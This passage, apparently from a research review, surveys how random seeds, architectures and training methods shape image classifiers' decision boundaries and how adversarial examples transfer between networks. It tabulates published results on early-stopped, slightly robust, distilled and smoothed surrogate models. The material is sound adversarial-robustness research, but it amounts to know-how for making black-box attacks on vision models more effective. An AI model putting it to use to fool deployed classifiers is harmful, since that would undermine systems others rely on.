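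In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) measured churn on test images across runs that differed in the initial weights, the order of the training images and the random changes to those images. The table gives averages over ten runs. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes.

| Data set and network | Accuracy | Churn | Churn on images one run labels correctly | Churn on images one run mislabels |
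|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 11.4% | 68.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-v2-50 | 76.0% | 15.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% |

Accuracy varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points between runs, so comparing accuracies would not reveal this disagreement. Churn cannot exceed the sum of the two runs' error rates, which is about 12% for CIFAR-10. If the runs made their mistakes independently, churn on CIFAR-10 would be at least 11.3%. The measured churn is 5.7%, about half of that, so the runs share many of their mistakes.

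Two runs can label an image differently even when their probabilities for it are almost the same. If run A gives 0.55 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog", and run B gives 0.48 and 0.52, the labels differ although each probability differs by only 0.07. Such near ties occur close to the decision boundary. To see whether they explain the churn, Bhojanapalli and colleagues also compared the runs' full lists of probabilities. These differed substantially too, so churn is not merely a side effect of picking the top class. However, an average difference over all images doesn't show how many of the disagreements were near ties.

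### Initial weights, data order and rounding

Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-10 with some of the seed's random choices held constant, to separate their effects. On ordinary processors, churn was 8.0% when all the choices varied. It fell to 5.7% when the runs had the same initial weights, but only to 7.9% when they had the same image order and random changes to the images. When all of these were held constant, churn was zero.

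On graphics processors, churn was still 3.7% with everything held constant. These chips can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and the networks' weights diverged within 100 training steps. Fixing the seed on these chips therefore does not guarantee the same boundary.

Different initial weights alone cause nearly as much churn as all the random choices together, and a different image order alone causes about 70% as much, so the effects are not additive. This would make sense if any early difference between two runs tends to grow during training, whatever its source. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a single bit of the initial weights produced a very different network. They also report that two earlier studies disagreed about whether initial weights or data order matters more.

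Snapp and Shamir (2021), in *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks*, examined the same two sources with artificial data, where they knew the true probability of each label. The inputs had 32 yes-or-no features, and in most experiments a linear model generated the labels. They trained pairs of models on the same examples and varied whether the pair shared its initial weights and how far each model's examples could move from their original order. They measured differences in predicted probability, not churn.

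Pairs of linear models learned almost identical weights even with different starting points and heavy shuffling. Adding a single hidden unit changed this. With a ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes on positive ones, models with different initial weights made predictions that differed by about 1% of the true probability. With enough shuffling, models with identical initial weights differed by at least that much. The average loss stayed about the same throughout.

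A linear model trained this way has one best solution, so the random choices mainly affect how close training gets to it. A network has many solutions that fit the data about equally well, and these can give different predictions for the same input. This supports Katzir and Elovici's view that chance matters for neural networks, but the shuffling results show that initial weights are only one source of randomness.

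### A plane through three images

Churn on test images reveals little about where the boundary runs between them. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, therefore mapped decision regions on flat slices of input space. Three images x₁, x₂ and x₃ define a plane, just as three points in a room do. One axis is v = x₂ − x₁, and the other is w, the part of x₃ − x₁ that is perpendicular to v. Each point on the plane has the form

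x₁ + a·v + b·w,

and is a blend of the three images. After scaling the first axis, Somepalli and colleagues varied a and b from −0.1 to 1.1 and recorded the network's label at each point.

To compare two networks, they took 2,500 points on each of 500 planes and calculated the share that both networks label identically. They liken this score to "intersection over union", a common measure of overlap, but their formula divides by all the points in the plane, so the score is the rate of agreement. Subtracting it from 100% gives the churn on the plane.

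The table compares runs with different seeds. WideResNet-30 is an especially wide convolutional network, ViT is a small vision transformer, and MLP-Mixer mixes information between image patches without convolutions. The figures for agreement on test images come from the supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022). The altered images are test images after random rotation, blurring, cropping and similar changes.

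| Network, CIFAR-10 | Agreement on test images | On altered test images | On the planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-30 | 96.2% | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| ViT | 86.9% | 78.4% | 75.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.6% | 69.9% | 66.5% |

Two ResNet-18s disagreed on 4% of the test images but on 16% of the points in the planes. Somepalli and colleagues called the large regions on the maps reproducible because they look much the same from run to run. But an attacker who used one run's map to predict another run's labels would get about one point in six wrong.

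The training method also affected agreement. For ResNet-18, agreement was 79.8% with Adam and 83.7% with standard stochastic gradient descent. It rose to 87.2% when stochastic gradient descent was combined with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. These changes barely affected agreement for MLP-Mixer.

### Different designs on the same planes

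Somepalli and colleagues also compared networks of different designs. The convolutional networks had similar regions, whether or not they used skip connections, which carry information past some of the layers. The regions of the vision transformer, MLP-Mixer and a fully connected network differed clearly from those of the convolutional networks and from one another. In one plane, for example, the transformer and MLP-Mixer had an "automobile" region in every run, while none of the convolutional networks had one.

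Some of this difference is due to accuracy. With standard gradient descent, ResNet-18 labelled 95.3% of the test images correctly and the transformer only 75.5%, so they must disagree on at least 19.8% of them. This is hard to reconcile with Somepalli and colleagues' remark that the two models have very different boundaries but make similar predictions on test data. A transformer as accurate as the ResNet might have had regions more like the ResNet's.

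They also trained student networks to imitate a teacher's outputs. In almost every combination of teacher and student, the student's decision regions matched the teacher's better than did those of a normally trained network with the same design and initial weights as the student. A surrogate trained on a target's answers may therefore reproduce some of the target's boundary as well as its labels.

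### Network width and wrong labels

The effect of the seed also depends on a network's size. Somepalli and colleagues varied the width of ResNet-18 by changing the number of filters per layer. They trained the networks both with correct labels and with 20% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones.

When some training labels were wrong, agreement between seeds was high for very narrow networks and for wide ones, but fell sharply in between, at about a sixth of the standard width. A network of this size has barely enough capacity to fit most of the training labels, and its decision regions broke into many small pieces that differed between runs. Mislabelled training images were just inside the boundaries of regions with their assigned labels, whereas at the standard width they were near the middle of larger, smoother regions. With correct labels, agreement fell in the same way, but much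 less.

The supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* reports the same pattern when the order of the training data changed instead of the initial weights, so either source of randomness can make the boundary unstable at this width. A single figure for "the effect of the seed" would be misleading, because the effect depends on how well the network's size suits the data.

### Far from the data

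Katzir and Elovici argued that chance determines the boundary where there are few training points. Somepalli and colleagues mapped such areas on planes through images of random pixels and found large, uniform regions with few boundaries. One DenseNet labelled all of these images "bird", while a vision transformer labelled them "frog" or "automobile". They mapped one network per design, so it is unclear whether a DenseNet trained from another seed would also label the images "bird".

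Somepalli and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the uniformity. Let f be a network's output for one class, between 0 and 1, for images with n pixel values. Suppose f changes by at most L/√n per unit of distance. For an image of random pixels, f is then within t of its median value with probability at least

1 − L · e^(−πnt²/L²) / (πt√n).

(The published statement has 2π in the exponent, but the proof supports only π.) For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072. If L is 5 and t is 0.1, the output is within 0.1 of the median for at least 99.4% of random images.

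The outputs of ordinary networks change too quickly for this guarantee to be useful. If a network labels an image with 99% confidence and the boundary is 0.5 away, the output must fall by at least 0.49 over that distance. It therefore changes at a rate of about 1 somewhere, so L is at least about 54 and the bound for t = 0.1 is below zero. The uniform regions have been observed, but the theorem does not explain them for networks that are easy to fool.

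Adversarial examples do not lie in these remote areas, and they usually do not lie on planes through real images. The classifiers' agreement on those planes may therefore be quite different from their agreement on adversarial examples.

### Measuring the nearest boundary

Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary close to real images. In their search for perpendicular directions in which it is near, they looked each time for a perturbation δ that minimises

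1/loss(x + δ) + κ · ‖δ‖,

while changing the label and keeping every pixel within its allowed range. The second term keeps the perturbation short, and the program adjusts its weight κ during the search.

They had found 50 directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images (ten per class). To check the space between these directions, they drew 100 random mixtures of them and searched along each mixture for the boundary. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly as they mixed more directions, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie only in isolated pockets. But they counted only boundary points within the allowed pixel range, which excluded up to 60% of the mixtures for the ordinary network, probably including many with a distant boundary.

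To measure curvature, they treated a small piece of the boundary as a surface with a height above a flat base. In two dimensions this is a curve with height g(u), and its curvature is, apart from its sign,

g″ / (1 + g′²)^(3/2),

where g′ is the slope and g″ the rate at which the slope changes. For example, the curve g(u) = 1 − u²/4 has a curvature of size one half at u = 0, which means a radius of 2. An image at the origin is 1 away from this point, and the curve bends towards the image on both sides. If it bent so sharply that the radius was less than 1, some other point on the curve would be closer to the image.

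In d dimensions, the same calculation gives d − 1 curvatures at each boundary point (3,071 for CIFAR-10), one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along the surface. The method needs a smooth boundary, so Paiton and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with smooth units instead of ReLUs. They measured curvature for 50 images and ten of the nearest-boundary directions per image.

The boundary was more curved near adversarial examples than between pairs of test images, and more curved along the directions to the nearest boundary than along random ones. The planes used by Somepalli and colleagues run between real images, so they mostly cross the flatter parts of the boundary. An attack crosses the more curved parts, where a boundary map from another training run may be less reliable.

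### Training method, architecture and seed

Paiton and colleagues compared ordinarily and adversarially trained versions of two architectures, ResNet-50 and the much larger WideResNet-70-16. The two ordinarily trained networks had similar boundary distances. The two adversarially trained networks differed more, with the boundary farther away for WideResNet. The training method affected boundary distance much more than the architecture did.

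The ResNet-50 accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report are converted below into the number of images, out of 100, for which the search found a boundary within a given distance.

| Distance | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 28 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 97 |

Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter. These results do not show that architecture matters little in general, because both networks are convolutional, and Somepalli and colleagues also found that convolutional networks resemble one another. Adversarial training is designed to move the boundary away from the training images, so one would expect it to have a large effect on distance.

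Paiton and colleagues used only one seed for each of the four CIFAR-10 networks. They justified this with their five-seed check on MNIST, in which boundary distances varied less between seeds than between images. The search also found similar numbers of nearest-boundary directions across seeds, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They state that curvature was consistent across seeds too, but their data on seeds cover only distances and numbers of directions.

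This check only weakly supports using a single seed on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images, compared with 50 for every CIFAR-10 image, and the boundary often lay outside the allowed pixel range. The standard is also lenient, because boundary distance varies so much from image to image that it can vary less between seeds and still change enough to stop a minimum-distance example from transferring.

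### The same averages with different boundaries

Two runs can have the same average boundary distance and still assign different labels to every point tested near the boundary. In the example below, a line extends from each of four images in a fixed direction, and each run's predicted label changes once along it.

| Image | Run A's boundary | Run B's boundary | Point tested | Which run is fooled there |
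|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | B |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 | A |
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | B |
| 4 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | A |

Both runs have a mean distance of 2.5. The runs differ by 0.2 for any one image, while the distances for different images range from about 1 to 4. By the standard of the MNIST check, the two runs are very consistent. Both also label all four original images correctly, so there is no churn on those images.

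A minimum-distance attack on run A that stops 0.05 past the boundary fools run B only for images 1 and 3. The same attack on run B fools run A only for images 2 and 4. With a step of 4.2 along each line, every example fools both runs.

Two boundaries can likewise have the same overall mix of curvatures but lie in different places. If a wavy line slides sideways by half a wave, it keeps its shape and average height, but its peaks are now where its troughs were. Most vertical paths therefore cross the original and shifted lines at different heights.

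A training recipe is statistically reproducible if quantities such as mean distance, spread and typical curvature stay the same from run to run. It is pointwise reproducible if each input also gets the same label. For inputs near the boundary, this requires the boundary to be in the same place. Paiton and colleagues checked statistical reproducibility, while churn and the agreement scores of Somepalli and colleagues measure pointwise reproducibility.

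Banerjee and colleagues use another statistical measure. For two classes, they take the difference between a network's two scores at each test input, which is zero at the decision boundary, and compare the distributions of these differences across runs. They argue that this can reveal variation that accuracy or churn would miss, because it accounts for how strongly a network favours a label. But it ignores which input produced which difference. If the differences for two images are +3 and −3 in run A and −3 and +3 in run B, the distributions are identical even though the churn is 100%.

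How often two runs disagree also depends on which inputs are tested. On Somepalli and colleagues' planes, VGG-19 networks with different seeds gave different labels at 19% of the points. In Katzir and Elovici's CIFAR-10 experiment, targets with the same design as the surrogate labeled 77% of the adversarial examples differently from it. The attack had placed those examples just past the surrogate's boundary, so the 77% does not measure how far apart the boundaries are.

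Paiton and colleagues did not test whether two seeds' boundaries coincide. Researchers could use their method to test this by measuring the distance to a second network's boundary along each of the 50 directions found on the first. Tramèr and colleagues made a similar comparison for two MNIST networks in 2017. Repeating it for many pairs of seeds on CIFAR-10 would show how much longer a perturbation must be to fool the second network as well.

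## 2020 to 2026: how the learning algorithm shapes the boundary and transfer

Changing a network's learning method can affect its boundary more than changing the random seed does. The effect on transfer depends on whether the new method is used to train the surrogate or the target. Retraining the target moves the boundary that an adversarial example has to cross, while retraining the surrogate changes only which perturbations the attack finds. Most of the research is about surrogates, and it has found that an ordinary, fully trained network is seldom the best one.

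### Stopping the surrogate's training early

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, saved a copy of each network after every pass through the CIFAR-10 training images and later attacked the copies. For each network, they called the copy with the lowest loss on held-out images fully trained, and this copy came from between passes 80 and 89. They called earlier copies with a higher loss undertrained.

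The first experiment compared two ResNet-18s at many stages of training. Adversarial examples made on surrogates from roughly passes 20 to 40 transferred best to targets at almost every stage, even when the target was at a different stage.

The table gives the accuracy of fully trained target models on adversarial examples made on a ResNet-18. Each pixel value could change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the usual 255 steps. The accuracies cover all test images, and lower accuracy means more transfer.

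| Target | Undertrained surrogate | Fully trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2.2% | 22.4% |
| SENet-18 | 2.8% | 24.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.8% | 22.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.1% | 21.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 5.6% | 35.4% |

Miller and Vosoughi picked the best stage after seeing the results on the targets, which makes the undertrained surrogates look slightly better than they are. But for five of their six attacks, the same stage was best against every target, so an attacker could find it by testing on other models.

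The gains on ImageNet were smaller and less consistent. A ResNet-18's accuracy was 17.1% on adversarial examples made with a fully trained DenseNet-121 and 5.3% on those made with an early-stopped one. But when the surrogate was a MobileNetV2, examples from the fully trained copy transferred better to three of the five targets.

Their explanation is that an undertrained network's loss has less curvature and fewer local peaks. Wu and colleagues and Demontis and colleagues had blamed that kind of irregularity for failed transfer.

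This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the surrogate's whole boundary should resemble the target's. An undertrained network is less accurate, so its boundary is presumably a worse copy of a fully trained target's, yet adversarial examples made on it cross the target's boundary more often. Wu and colleagues found that accurate surrogates transfer better, but they compared an old, weak design with a modern one. Late in a single training run, transfer can fall as accuracy continues to improve.

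### A slightly robust surrogate

Adversarial training also changes the surrogate, and two perturbation sizes matter. The training budget is the largest perturbation the network is trained to resist, and the attack budget is the largest the attacker may use afterwards.

In 2021, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, compared ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different perturbation budgets, measured as straight-line length. They attacked 1,000 photographs with a budget of 16/255, aiming for a randomly chosen wrong label for each. The table gives the share of all 1,000 images that the target classified as the chosen label. ViT and CLIP are transformers, and CLIP was trained to match images with captions.

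| Training budget of surrogate | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 43.6% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 73.1% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 55.0% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

In 2016, Liu and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on a single surrogate almost never get another classifier to predict a label chosen in advance. Better attacks account for part of the progress since then, as the first row shows. But the ordinary surrogate was still nearly useless against the two transformers, and a slightly robust one worked much better.

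Changing every number in a 224×224-pixel image by 16/255 gives a perturbation of length 24, about 240 times the training budget of 0.1.

Springer and colleagues attribute the result to the features that networks use. A slightly robust network cannot depend on the most fragile patterns, so an attack on it has to alter patterns that many other networks also use. A surrogate trained against larger perturbations does not use many of the non-robust features that ordinary targets still rely on. Attacks on it leave those features unchanged, so transfer falls again.

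To test the first part of this explanation, they made perturbations that targeted chosen values in the surrogate's last hidden layer rather than a chosen label. Perturbations made on slightly robust networks had the intended effect inside other networks, while those made on ordinary networks mostly did not. This supports the idea of shared features, although every surrogate in the study was a ResNet-50.

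The best training budget also depends on the loss the attack uses. The figures above come from an attack that directly raises the chosen label's score. When Springer and colleagues used the standard classification loss instead, a training budget of 1 worked better than 0.1 on eight of the ten targets they list.

### Smoothness against similarity

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* explains the rise and fall in transfer as a trade-off between the surrogate's smoothness and the similarity of its gradients to the target's. A small training budget makes the surrogate much smoother and its gradients only slightly less similar. Raising the budget further adds little smoothness and reduces similarity more.

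The gain in smoothness follows from what adversarial training minimises. For a training image x and a training budget ε, the loss under the worst perturbation is

ℓ(x) + [max ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)], with the maximum over all δ no longer than ε.

The first term is the ordinary loss. If x is already at a local minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero, and the term in brackets is approximately

½ · σ · ε²,

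where σ is the curvature of the loss in the direction in which it bends most. Training therefore penalises curvature, and the penalty grows with the square of the budget. With σ = 4, it is 0.02 for a budget of 0.1 and 0.5 for a budget of 0.5. (Where the gradient is not zero, the bracket also contains a term for its size, so training penalises steep slopes as well.)

The paper measures smoothness by averaging σ over many images, which is a more local measure than the constant β in *TRS*. The experiments used ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with three seeds per setting. As the training budget grew from zero, σ dropped steeply and then levelled off, because the networks were already very smooth. Gradient similarity fell gradually throughout. Transfer rose and then declined, peaking at a training budget that depended on the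 data set and the attack budget.

### Why similarity falls

The paper gives no such derivation for the fall in similarity, but proposes that two models have more similar gradients if they learn from the same data distribution. Adversarial training adds perturbed images to the data, and a larger perturbation budget allows images farther from ordinary ones, so the surrogate in effect learns from a different distribution than the target.

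To test this, the researchers changed the surrogates' training data in four other ways:

- Cutout blanks out part of each image.
- Label smoothing moves some of each label's weight to the wrong classes.
- Mixup blends two images and their labels.
- Cutmix pastes a piece of one image into another and blends the labels.

All four are common ways to improve a network's accuracy on new images. The table gives the success rates of non-targeted attacks on an ordinary VGG-16, with a budget of 8/255, for the weakest and strongest version of each change.

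| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10, weakest / strongest | ImageNette, weakest / strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 28.7% |
| Cutout | 71.9% / 53.1% | 28.3% / 25.1% |
| Label smoothing | 44.8% / 46.8% | 13.2% / 9.1% |
| Mixup | 49.1% / 27.6% | 20.7% / 11.5% |
| Cutmix | 37.6% / 15.7% | 16.5% / 8.9% |

Gradient similarity mostly fell along with transfer. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the average cosine similarity between the gradients of a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 was 0.141. It was 0.103 when the ResNet-18 was trained with Cutout, 0.047 with label smoothing, 0.036 with Cutmix and 0.035 with Mixup.

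Label smoothing is a good test of the trade-off because it made the surrogates smoother on both data sets but reduced their similarity. The added smoothness should have helped transfer, but the loss of similarity evidently outweighed it. The other changes had no consistent effect on smoothness, although on CIFAR-10 they mostly reduced it.

These results also show that a model can generalise well and still be a poor surrogate. The strong augmentations that left the smallest gap between training and test accuracy produced the surrogates whose adversarial examples transferred worst.

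The evidence is less direct for adversarial training. The three changes with large effects all alter the labels, which adversarial training does not. Cutout, which like adversarial training alters only the images, reduced similarity slightly on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on ImageNette. The experiments therefore support the claim that changing the training distribution can reduce similarity, but they don't establish that this is why a large adversarial-training budget reduces it.

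### Flat minima and smooth inputs

Adding a penalty to the training loss can also make a surrogate smoother without changing its data. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* compares penalties on two kinds of gradient. One kind measures how the output changes with the image, and the other measures how the loss changes with the network's weights. Penalising the second kind steers training towards flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation also aims for flat minima, by minimising the highest loss found within a distance ρ of the current weights.

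Flatness in the weights and smoothness in the input are different properties, but the first layer of a network links them. Suppose that this layer multiplies the image x by a matrix of weights W. Moving the image by δ changes the result by Wδ. Leaving the image alone and changing the weights by

E = (Wδ)xᵀ / ‖x‖²

has exactly the same effect, because Ex = Wδ. A network that tolerates every weight change up to size ρ on this image must therefore tolerate every image change for which ‖Wδ‖ is at most ρ‖x‖.

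The link between flat minima and smoothness in the input is weak in practice. The matrix E depends on the image, so a weight change that imitates a perturbation of one image affects the others differently, while training for flatness considers the loss over many images together. In the paper's measurements, flat minima made the networks smoother in the input, but much less than penalties on input gradients did, especially on CIFAR-10.

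If smoothness alone determined transfer, models trained with input-gradient penalties should always produce the adversarial examples that transfer best. The table uses the same target and attack budget as the previous table.

| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 28.7% |
| Adversarial | 82.7% | 52.1% |
| Penalty on the loss's input gradient | 93.2% | 62.5% |
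| Penalty on the scores' input gradients | 91.3% | 68.5% |
| Penalty on the weight gradient | 87.1% | 33.3% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 94.1% | 58.7% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation and penalty on the scores' input gradients | 96.6% | 76.6% |

Sharpness-aware minimisation beat penalising the loss's input gradient in 11 of 12 non-targeted comparisons on CIFAR-10 (four targets at three attack budgets) but lost in 11 of 12 on ImageNette. This qualifies Demontis and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples transfer better from more strongly regularised surrogates.

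Sharpness-aware minimisation makes up for its lower smoothness with higher similarity. It raised the cosine similarity with an ordinary VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.196, and in a comparison of networks with the same design, it was the only method that improved alignment with networks trained by each of the other methods. Somepalli and colleagues found that two ResNet-18s trained with it agree more often on how to classify points on planes between images. Both results suggest that the boundary depends less on chance when training reaches a flat minimum, although neither study tested this directly.

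Another experiment in the paper supports the idea that transfer depends on where training ends up. The researchers took surrogates trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, trained them further with ordinary gradient descent, and attacked a group of the resulting networks at once. Attacking several networks usually helps transfer, but here the success rate on a ResNet-50 fell from 76.8% for the single original surrogate to 70.8% for the group, at an attack budget of 4/255. When the further training also used sharpness-aware minimisation, the group's success rate was 81.5%.

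### Testing the trade-off with regressions

To check how much of the variation between surrogates the two properties explain, the researchers fitted a regression for each target and attack budget:

success rate ≈ a + b · smoothness + c · similarity.

Together, the two properties accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success rates (R² of 0.69 to 0.92). R² rose by at most 0.05 when the fit also included the surrogate's accuracy and how often the attack fooled the surrogate itself, so those two factors mattered little among surrogates that were all fairly accurate and easy to fool.

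The table gives the separate correlations for one target design on both data sets.

| DenseNet-121 as target | Correlation with smoothness | Correlation with similarity | R² for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, attack budget 4/255 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, attack budget 16/255 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNette, attack budget 4/255 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| ImageNette, attack budget 16/255 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

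On CIFAR-10, similarity mattered less and smoothness more as the attack budget grew. This makes sense geometrically, because the gradient at the image is reliable for a long step only if it changes slowly. On ImageNette, however, similarity was the better predictor at every budget.

The fits are good, but they don't establish a general law. Many of the surrogates were trained with the same few methods at different strengths, so they are not independent data points, and those methods change more than these two properties. An attacker also cannot measure a surrogate's similarity to an unknown target.

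### Learning from other networks

Somepalli and colleagues found that distillation, in which a student network imitates a teacher's outputs, makes the student's decision regions more like the teacher's. *Teach Me to Trick* tested whether distillation also makes the student a better surrogate for a third network. The student, a ResNet-18, learned CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161, switching teachers every four passes. The target was a GoogLeNet.

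All perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 25 on a scale from 0 to 255. Each rate is the share of adversarial images that GoogLeNet misclassified.

| Examples made on | One step along the gradient | One step along its signs | Up to ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet itself | 80% | 88% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 teacher | 69% | 78% | 93% |
| Both teachers together | 69% | 77% | 96% |
| Student | 78% | 86% | 95% |

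After one step, the student's examples were almost as effective as GoogLeNet's own. After ten steps, they succeeded even more often, but they no longer outperformed examples from the pair of teachers.

The paper attributes this to the student's boundary matching GoogLeNet's only close to the image. In its plots around one image, the boundaries match only out to about 6 pixel steps from it.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the one-step and ten-step perturbations are about the same size, and both end well outside the area in which the boundaries coincided. The one-step attack uses the student's gradient only at the original image, where it apparently points in nearly the right direction for GoogLeNet. The ten-step attack also uses gradients from points along the way, where they are less reliable. The student also had little room for a lead after ten steps, since the teachers together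 already reached 96%.

The student's advantage depended on the distillation settings, and the table shows the one that transferred best. When the researchers made the teachers' probabilities more even across classes, the student's success rate after one gradient step fell to 68%, no better than the teachers'. They tested only one target, GoogLeNet, so the student's adversarial examples may transfer less well to other networks.

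### Changing the target's training

So far the target has been an ordinary network. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* also retrained the target, a VGG-16, and attacked it with CIFAR-10 adversarial examples made on several ResNet-18 surrogates. The table shows non-targeted success rates, with the last column for the surrogate trained with both sharpness-aware minimisation and the penalty on the scores' input gradients.

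| Target's training | Ordinary surrogate | Surrogate trained like the target | Smooth, flat surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, budget 0.01 | 51.3% | 77.0% | 89.2% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.05 | 22.5% | 69.6% | 47.1% |
| Cutout | 76.3% | 79.1% | 97.0% |
| Label smoothing | 72.3% | 46.7% | 96.9% |
| Cutmix | 79.5% | 54.6% | 97.6% |
| Mixup | 69.3% | 54.4% | 94.5% |

Training the surrogate like the target does not always improve transfer. With a Mixup-trained target, the average cosine between surrogate and target gradients at the original image was 0.160 for a Mixup-trained surrogate and only 0.038 for an ordinary one, yet the ordinary surrogate's examples transferred more often. Closer alignment at that point was evidently not enough to make transfer more likely. Mixup tends to make networks less smooth on CIFAR-10, which may have reduced the matched surrogate's transfer more than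 the closer alignment increased it.

Attacks built on an ordinary surrogate succeeded only 22.5% of the time against the target adversarially trained with the larger budget, while attacks built on a surrogate trained the same way as the target succeeded 69.6% of the time. The target's boundary was therefore still within reach for many images, but the attacks built on the ordinary surrogate failed to find it. Tramèr and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion about adversarial training in 2017. Springer and colleagues also found that attacks built on ordinary ImageNet surrogates could not make strongly robust networks give a chosen label, and that success rose as the surrogates became more robust.

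### Robust networks attacking one another

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested the same interaction on a wider range of designs. They adversarially trained 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers on ImageNet, using perturbations of up to 2/255 per pixel value, and compared them with ordinarily trained versions. For the main transfer test, they used four of the designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. The table gives the targets' mean accuracy on 2,000 images perturbed by up to 16/255, so lower accuracy again means more transfer.

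| Surrogate | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Comparisons down a column are the most reliable because they keep the targets fixed. Replacing ordinary surrogates with adversarially trained ones reduced accuracy by 35 percentage points on the robust targets but by only 6 on the ordinary targets.

Awad and colleagues also contrast the 13.2% for robust networks attacking one another with the 32.9% for ordinary ones, and suggest that adversarial training creates a shared weakness. This comparison exaggerates the effect because the 36 adversarially trained networks start from a lower accuracy, labelling only 50 to 72% of unperturbed images correctly.

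Their explanation is that adversarially trained networks rely on the same meaningful parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head, body and legs, while ordinary networks rely on texture and background. This is a plausible interpretation rather than a measured result, because it is based on maps of which pixels influenced the networks' decisions for a few example images.

The results are compatible with the trade-off but do not test it, because a single training budget cannot show transfer rising and then falling. It is also unclear which side of the peak this budget is on. A change of 2/255 to every value in a 224-by-224-pixel color image has a Euclidean length of about 3, which is 30 times the budget of 0.1 that worked best against convolutional networks in Springer and colleagues' main comparison. Limits on length and limits per pixel value are not directly comparable, but if these surrogates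 were past the peak, one would expect the modest gain seen against ordinary targets.

### Smaller perturbations and other defences

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that an attack budget of 16/255 allows perturbations large enough to damage the content of an image, so many networks can fail without sharing a weakness. Attacks at that budget may therefore not reveal what two networks have in common. For this reason, the paper relies mainly on a budget of 4/255 and on 500 images that all the compared systems labelled correctly before the attack.

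At this budget, adversarial examples rarely transferred between an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, despite their shared architecture. With a basic gradient attack, the ordinary network's examples fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time, and the robust network's examples fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. With six more elaborate attacks, these rates were no higher than 2.2% and 6.4%.

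Among robust networks of four different designs, adversarial examples made with the basic attack transferred 5.8% of the time on average. That rate is low, but even direct attacks fooled these networks only 14 to 42% of the time. On average, transferred attacks succeeded 12 to 23% as often as direct attacks on the same target. Every direct attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50, but the examples made on it fooled three other ordinary networks 2.8% of the time.

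At a larger budget of 16/255, examples made on a robust Swin transformer fooled four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time, while those made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three such networks 6.2% of the time. The paper takes this as a sign that large budgets make networks appear to share more than they do. The two surrogates differ in design as well as training, so robustness may not explain the whole gap.

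These figures fit the trade-off reasonably well. Strongly robust surrogates are smooth, but their gradients are less similar to those of ordinary networks. They should therefore do poorly with small perturbations, where similarity matters most, and better with large ones. However, the paper did not vary the training budget, and damage to the images would produce the same pattern.

It found much more transfer between purifiers, which defend a classifier by cleaning each image before it is classified. Examples made through one purifier fooled systems with other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average at a budget of 4/255, even though the purifiers' methods ranged from blurring and JPEG compression to image-generating diffusion models. All these systems used the same ordinary ResNet-50 behind the purifier, so they shared part of the boundary. The researchers reply that a shared classifier does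 not guarantee transfer, because examples made through weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger, diffusion-based ones.

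## 2025 and 2026: comparing seed, architecture and data in controlled tests

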